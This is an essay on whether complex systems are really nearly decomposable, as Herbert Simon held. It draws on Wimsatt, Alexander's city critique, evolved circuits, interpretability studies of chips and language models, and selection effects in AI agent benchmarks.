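Simon also proposed an "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. A tolerable description can then leave out nearly all possible interactions, just as Mother Hubbard could say that her cupboard was bare without listing everything it lacked. Simon calls this a generalisation of near-decomposability, but it is a much weaker claim, because most pairs of things can be weakly connected even in a system that doesn't divide into nearly separate parts. In a town of 1,000 people who each have ten friends there, only about 1% of all pairs are friends. If everyone's friends live in the same neighbourhood of 100 people, the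 town divides into ten groups with no friendships between them. If the friends are scattered at random, about 90% of friendships cross neighbourhood boundaries. Redrawing the boundaries would help a little, but no division would come close to separating the town as well as in the first case.

### The selection argument

Simon's doubt can be turned into an argument with three premises:

1. People can understand a complex system only by dividing it and considering a few parts at a time.
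2. Systems that do not divide well therefore tend to be missing from what people know, or to appear there with many of their connections left out.
3. The usual examples of complex systems come from what people know.

The examples would therefore look nearly decomposable even if most complex systems were not. Suppose scientists understand 80% of nearly decomposable systems and 5% of all others. If a fifth of the world's complex systems are nearly decomposable, they will make up 80% of the ones scientists understand. If three-fifths are, they will make up 96%. Familiar examples would look similar in both cases, so they are weak evidence of how common near-decomposability is.

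Simon describes one way connections get lost. People who draw a face usually start with the outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then the details of each. He suggests that they remember the face in much the same form, as a list of topics and subtopics. Such a list can record relations between the main features and relations within each feature, but not a relation between a detail of the eye and a detail of the mouth.

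Scientific methods can have the same effect. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, describes models that biologists used to study group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms. The modellers started from genes and individuals and made the usual simplifying assumptions for that level. One of these was equivalent to assuming that groups did not exist, so group selection had no significant effect in the models.

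The second premise is too strong if it means that people never notice systems they can't divide. People notice storms and financial crises, and a failed forecast draws attention to whatever the forecaster left out. Selection probably affects what people understand more than what they see. *Complex systems* (2011) observes that non-hierarchical systems are hard to find in biology but easy to find in society. A business lobby group, for example, may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy without being part of either. This difference may be because people live inside societies and hear about such connections, whereas a biologist has to discover each one.

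### Reasons that do not depend on the observer

The standard reply is that hierarchies form faster than non-hierarchical systems, whether or not anyone observes them. But that argument requires only that the parts be stable, and stable parts may still be strongly coupled.

A better reply comes from Simon's explanation of why the links between parts are so often weak. When hydrogen and oxygen atoms form a water molecule, they use up their capacity for strong bonds, leaving only weaker forces to link one molecule with another. A typical strong (covalent) bond has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond between molecules. Electrical forces are far stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges mostly cancel out inside small objects, so gravity matters more between planets. People's time for close contact is limited too. Where strong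 links are limited, we should expect clusters with weak links between them.

This explanation does not carry over to problems, because a choice's effect on one part of a problem does not reduce its effect on the others. The weight of a car's battery, for example, affects the brakes, the tyres and the suspension, and its effect on the brakes does not weaken its effect on the tyres. Matter could therefore be nearly decomposable at every level even if many design problems were not.

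Another reply is that predictions based on near-decomposability succeed. Simon's example is the thermodynamics of irreversible processes, which assumes that each small region has reached equilibrium internally while the whole has not, as in his building after the first few hours. Such predictions could have failed, so their success is evidence about those systems. It is weaker evidence about complex systems in general, because nobody has counted how often scientists tried this approximation and gave it up. Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, accepts that complex systems have a hierarchical structure but finds the hope that they are nearly decomposable a little optimistic. The connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict, and a small one may matter a lot.

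### Systems that divide in more than one way

There may also be no single correct way to divide a system into parts. *Complexity and Organization* (Wimsatt, 1974) compares a piece of granite with a fruit fly. If we divide the granite by chemical composition, density or how well it conducts heat, the boundaries fall in roughly the same places. If we divide the fly into organs, cell types or regions that develop together, the boundaries fall in different places. Wimsatt calls a system like the fly descriptively complex. It is also interactionally complex if causes in one description have important effects in another, so that studying it properly requires using more than one description together.

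Wimsatt uses a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins to explain why engineers seldom meet this difficulty. In a "composed" system, such as an electronic circuit, an engineer can learn everything about a part by studying it alone. In an "evolved" system, the parts have changed together for so long that they may be hard to identify. Mitochondria, for example, which supply energy to cells, descend from free-living bacteria, but most of the genes for their proteins are now in the cell's nucleus. A biologist who looked for the original stable parts would draw a boundary that the cell's present processes constantly cross. In *Herbert Simon’s Silent Revolution*, Callebaut (2007) reports that Wimsatt raised a similar objection to Simon in 1974, and concludes that the question is still open.

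The architect Christopher Alexander thought planners made the same mistake about cities. In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), he calls a collection of groups a tree if any two of them either share no elements or are nested one inside the other. Groups in a semilattice may also overlap, as long as the overlap is also a group. A tree built on 20 elements has at most 19 groups of two or more, while a semilattice on the same elements can have more than a million.

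Alexander's best example is Middlesbrough, a town of 200,000 people that the planner Ruth Glass proposed to divide into 29 neighbourhoods. She drew the boundaries where buildings, incomes and jobs changed most sharply. She also mapped who used the schools, youth clubs, post offices and grocers around one neighbourhood, and found that each drew people from a different area. Alexander points out that dividing a town into neighbourhoods assumes that people in one deal with people in another only through the neighbourhood as a whole, as if members of a family could make friends outside it only when the whole family did. This assumption is almost exactly Simon's condition for the long-run behaviour of a nearly decomposable system.

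Overlap alone doesn't show how strong the connections are. A town where a few people use a distant post office could still be nearly decomposable. London is a harder case for Simon, because hundreds of thousands of people work outside the community where they live. But Alexander could not draw a good city with the overlaps he wanted, and he warned that a garbage can is full of overlap too. Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, valued his mathematical approach but rejected some of his arguments and his conclusions.

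Alexander also gives evidence for the first premise of the selection argument. In experiments at Harvard, he and a colleague showed people patterns with overlapping units. The subjects almost always found a way to see the pattern as a tree, even when seeing the overlap would have helped with the task. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed people a pattern for about a quarter of a second, and many then drew it with the overlapping shapes separated. Scientists can look at a system for much longer, so these experiments show that people tend to see overlapping units as separate, not that they are unable to see the overlap.

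Planners then build what they can imagine, so a new town designed as a tree has fewer shared places than an old one. Many artificial systems may really be nearly decomposable because the people who made them could not have managed anything else.

Biologists and psychologists have learned to treat the division of a system into parts as a guess. Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, describe two steps in explaining how a living system works. In decomposition, researchers distinguish its components and activities. In localisation, they assign each activity to a component. Both steps are useful, but both can go wrong. *Parts as proxies* (2014) gives the example of the fight-or-flight response, which seems to be spread over much of the body. A researcher who looked for the one organ responsible would name either the wrong organ or only one of those involved.

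Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already has good explanations that use neither decomposition nor localization. If so, people can understand some systems without dividing them into parts, and the first premise of the selection argument is too strong. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on chains of chemical reactions in cells, defends dividing systems into parts but argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in these chains. Biochemists may be able to study the parts of a chain separately even if the links between them are not weak.

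Foss reports Philip Agre's view that Simon's argument strongly reflected the tone of its time. In 1962 large American organisations were much admired, and Alfred Chandler published *Strategy and Structure*, his study of firms made up of divisions. Agre thought this setting made the patterns Simon described easier to see. That would explain why examples of them came to mind, but it has no bearing on whether the patterns exist.

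### Circuits that nobody designed

One way around these difficulties is to let a computer produce systems that no human has had to understand. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using a chip whose connections software can rearrange. Thompson (1997) explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that he tested every candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulation, and let evolution go beyond the rules that engineers normally follow. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), after thousands of generations the circuit succeeded without a clock or external components.

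Thompson found that many of the 100 cells available to the circuit could be fixed at a constant value without harm. Fixing certain others made the circuit worse, even though no path of connections led from them to the working part. These cells must have influenced it in some way not shown in the circuit diagram, perhaps through the power supply or some other physical property of the chip. Engineers design circuits to keep such influences out, partly so that they can reason about one part at a time, but an evolutionary process does not depend on that kind of reasoning. Someone who looked only at the diagram would have wrongly left these cells out of the working circuit.

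This is one small circuit, so it does not show how often evolution produces such things. Two sets of simulations give a better idea of when it produces modules instead.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved simulated logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, z and w. One goal was to report whether x differs from y *and* z differs from w. The other goal replaced *and* with *or*. When the goal stayed the same throughout, the circuits that evolved were not modular. When it switched between the two every 20 generations, the circuits evolved separate modules for the two comparisons and could adapt quickly to each switch by changing how they combined the results. Switching between unrelated goals did not have this effect.

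In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) evolved modular neural networks in simulation without changing the goal. The networks received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and the task was to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both sides. In one condition, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other, it also penalised connections. After 25,000 generations, a standard measure of modularity was about 0.18 in the first condition and 0.42 in the second.

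So modules can arise without a human designer or observer, which is good evidence against the idea that they exist only in our descriptions. But a divisible task was not enough for modules to evolve reliably. There also had to be some further condition, such as a penalty for connections or changing goals that recombined the same parts. Both experiments used tasks that the researchers had built from two halves, so the results help explain when a divisible task leads to a divisible solution, but not how many tasks are divisible.

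### Looking for parts in chips and neural networks

People can also overlook modules that exist. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s. Its designers had divided it into parts with known functions, so the findings could be checked against the design. Jonas and Kording disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games from starting in 1,560, and stopped one or two in the remaining 385.

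A researcher who concluded that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, because the chip has no part for any particular game. Every game uses the same basic operations in a different order. The method revealed differences between transistors but not the parts the designers had put there. Failing to find parts in a brain this way is therefore weak evidence that the brain has none, at least until the method has passed a test like this one.

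Trained neural networks lie between the chip and the brain, because researchers can measure and alter everything inside them, but nobody designed their internal parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to produce the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The intermediate step was separable enough for them to replace it.

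Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they described in detail were successes. Because of this selection effect, a reader who saw only the case studies would think the model much easier to divide than the researchers did. For some of the other prompts, the model may still have parts that the method cannot detect, as with the microprocessor.

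A different approach is to train the network to be divisible. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all their connections forced to zero. They then looked for the smallest set of components that could do a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. As in the work of Clune and colleagues, limiting the connections produced cleaner parts. But the sparse models needed far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, so training that rewards only performance is unlikely to produce them. The researchers also chose simple tasks, so it is unclear whether more complicated abilities would separate as well.

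### Which tasks get into benchmarks?

Tests of AI agents also tend to select work with weak links to its surroundings. A task usually enters a benchmark because somebody could describe it briefly and score the result, preferably with a program. A brief description is enough only if the agent does not need most of what the people around the task know. A program can score the result only if success does not depend much on what happens elsewhere or later.

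The effect on the results could be large. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of self-contained tasks and 30% of tasks closely tied to other work. It will score 75% on a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are self-contained, but succeed at only 50% of the tasks in a job where 40% are self-contained.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tried to measure this kind of difference. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness" on 16 properties that tests often lack. A task gets a point, for example, if its surroundings change while the agent works, a mistake cannot be undone, or the agent has to coordinate with others. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored more than eight, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

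Agents did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point on the messiness scale lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after controlling for how long the task takes a person. But performance had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. This counts against the view that progress was limited to tidy tasks, though the evidence covers only the lower half of the scale and models that are now old. Messiness also differs from coupling, because an irreversible mistake makes a task harder even when all its parts are independent.

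In August 2025, METR followed this up by comparing two ways of judging the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. It passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that reviewers examined was ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix even the code that passed, which had problems such as missing documentation, too few tests and poor style. The tests did not check these requirements, many of which connect a piece of code to the rest of the project and the people who will maintain it. An evaluator who leaves out such requirements can make a task look more separable than it is. Later models may well meet them more often, particularly if somebody writes them down.

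Benchmarks mostly include tasks that can be separated from their surroundings, though such a task may still be tightly coupled inside. For example, a hard puzzle that fits on one page may be impossible to divide between two people. A high score shows that agents can do many self-contained tasks. To conclude that they could do a large project in pieces, we would also need to know that the project divides into tasks like these. Even the Remote Labor Index includes only work that a client had already managed to hand to a freelancer.

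### How could we tell the explanations apart?

The most direct test would be to choose systems before knowing whether anyone can divide them. A company could list every project it started in a given month, including those it later abandoned, and pick some at random. Researchers could then measure the coupling in each project by changing choices one at a time and in pairs. If benchmarks are representative of real work, the randomly picked projects should be about as weakly coupled as benchmark tasks. Much stronger coupling in the projects would mean that benchmark tasks are weakly coupled partly because of how people chose them.

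Forecasting offers another test, because an AI model can learn to predict a system from raw data without anyone first dividing it into parts. Researchers could train two models of the same kind. One would receive full detail about the whole system, while the other would receive detail about each part but only a summary of the rest. If the system is nearly decomposable, the first model should predict hardly any better than the second. If it predicted much better in many fields where scientists usually treat the parts separately, their divisions would be leaving out connections that matter. The two models would need equal amounts of data and computation, since otherwise the first might predict better for reasons unrelated to coupling.

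Neither test would remove all the selection bias. A company's list contains only projects that its managers thought people could do, and people need to divide their work. The missing cases are problems that nobody attempted, or that people gave up on because they could not find a way to split them. AI systems that can keep more of a problem in view at once might solve some of these without dividing them. If many of their solutions had no useful parts, that would suggest that Simon's second explanation, that we miss the parts of the world that are not nearly decomposable, accounts for more than his first.
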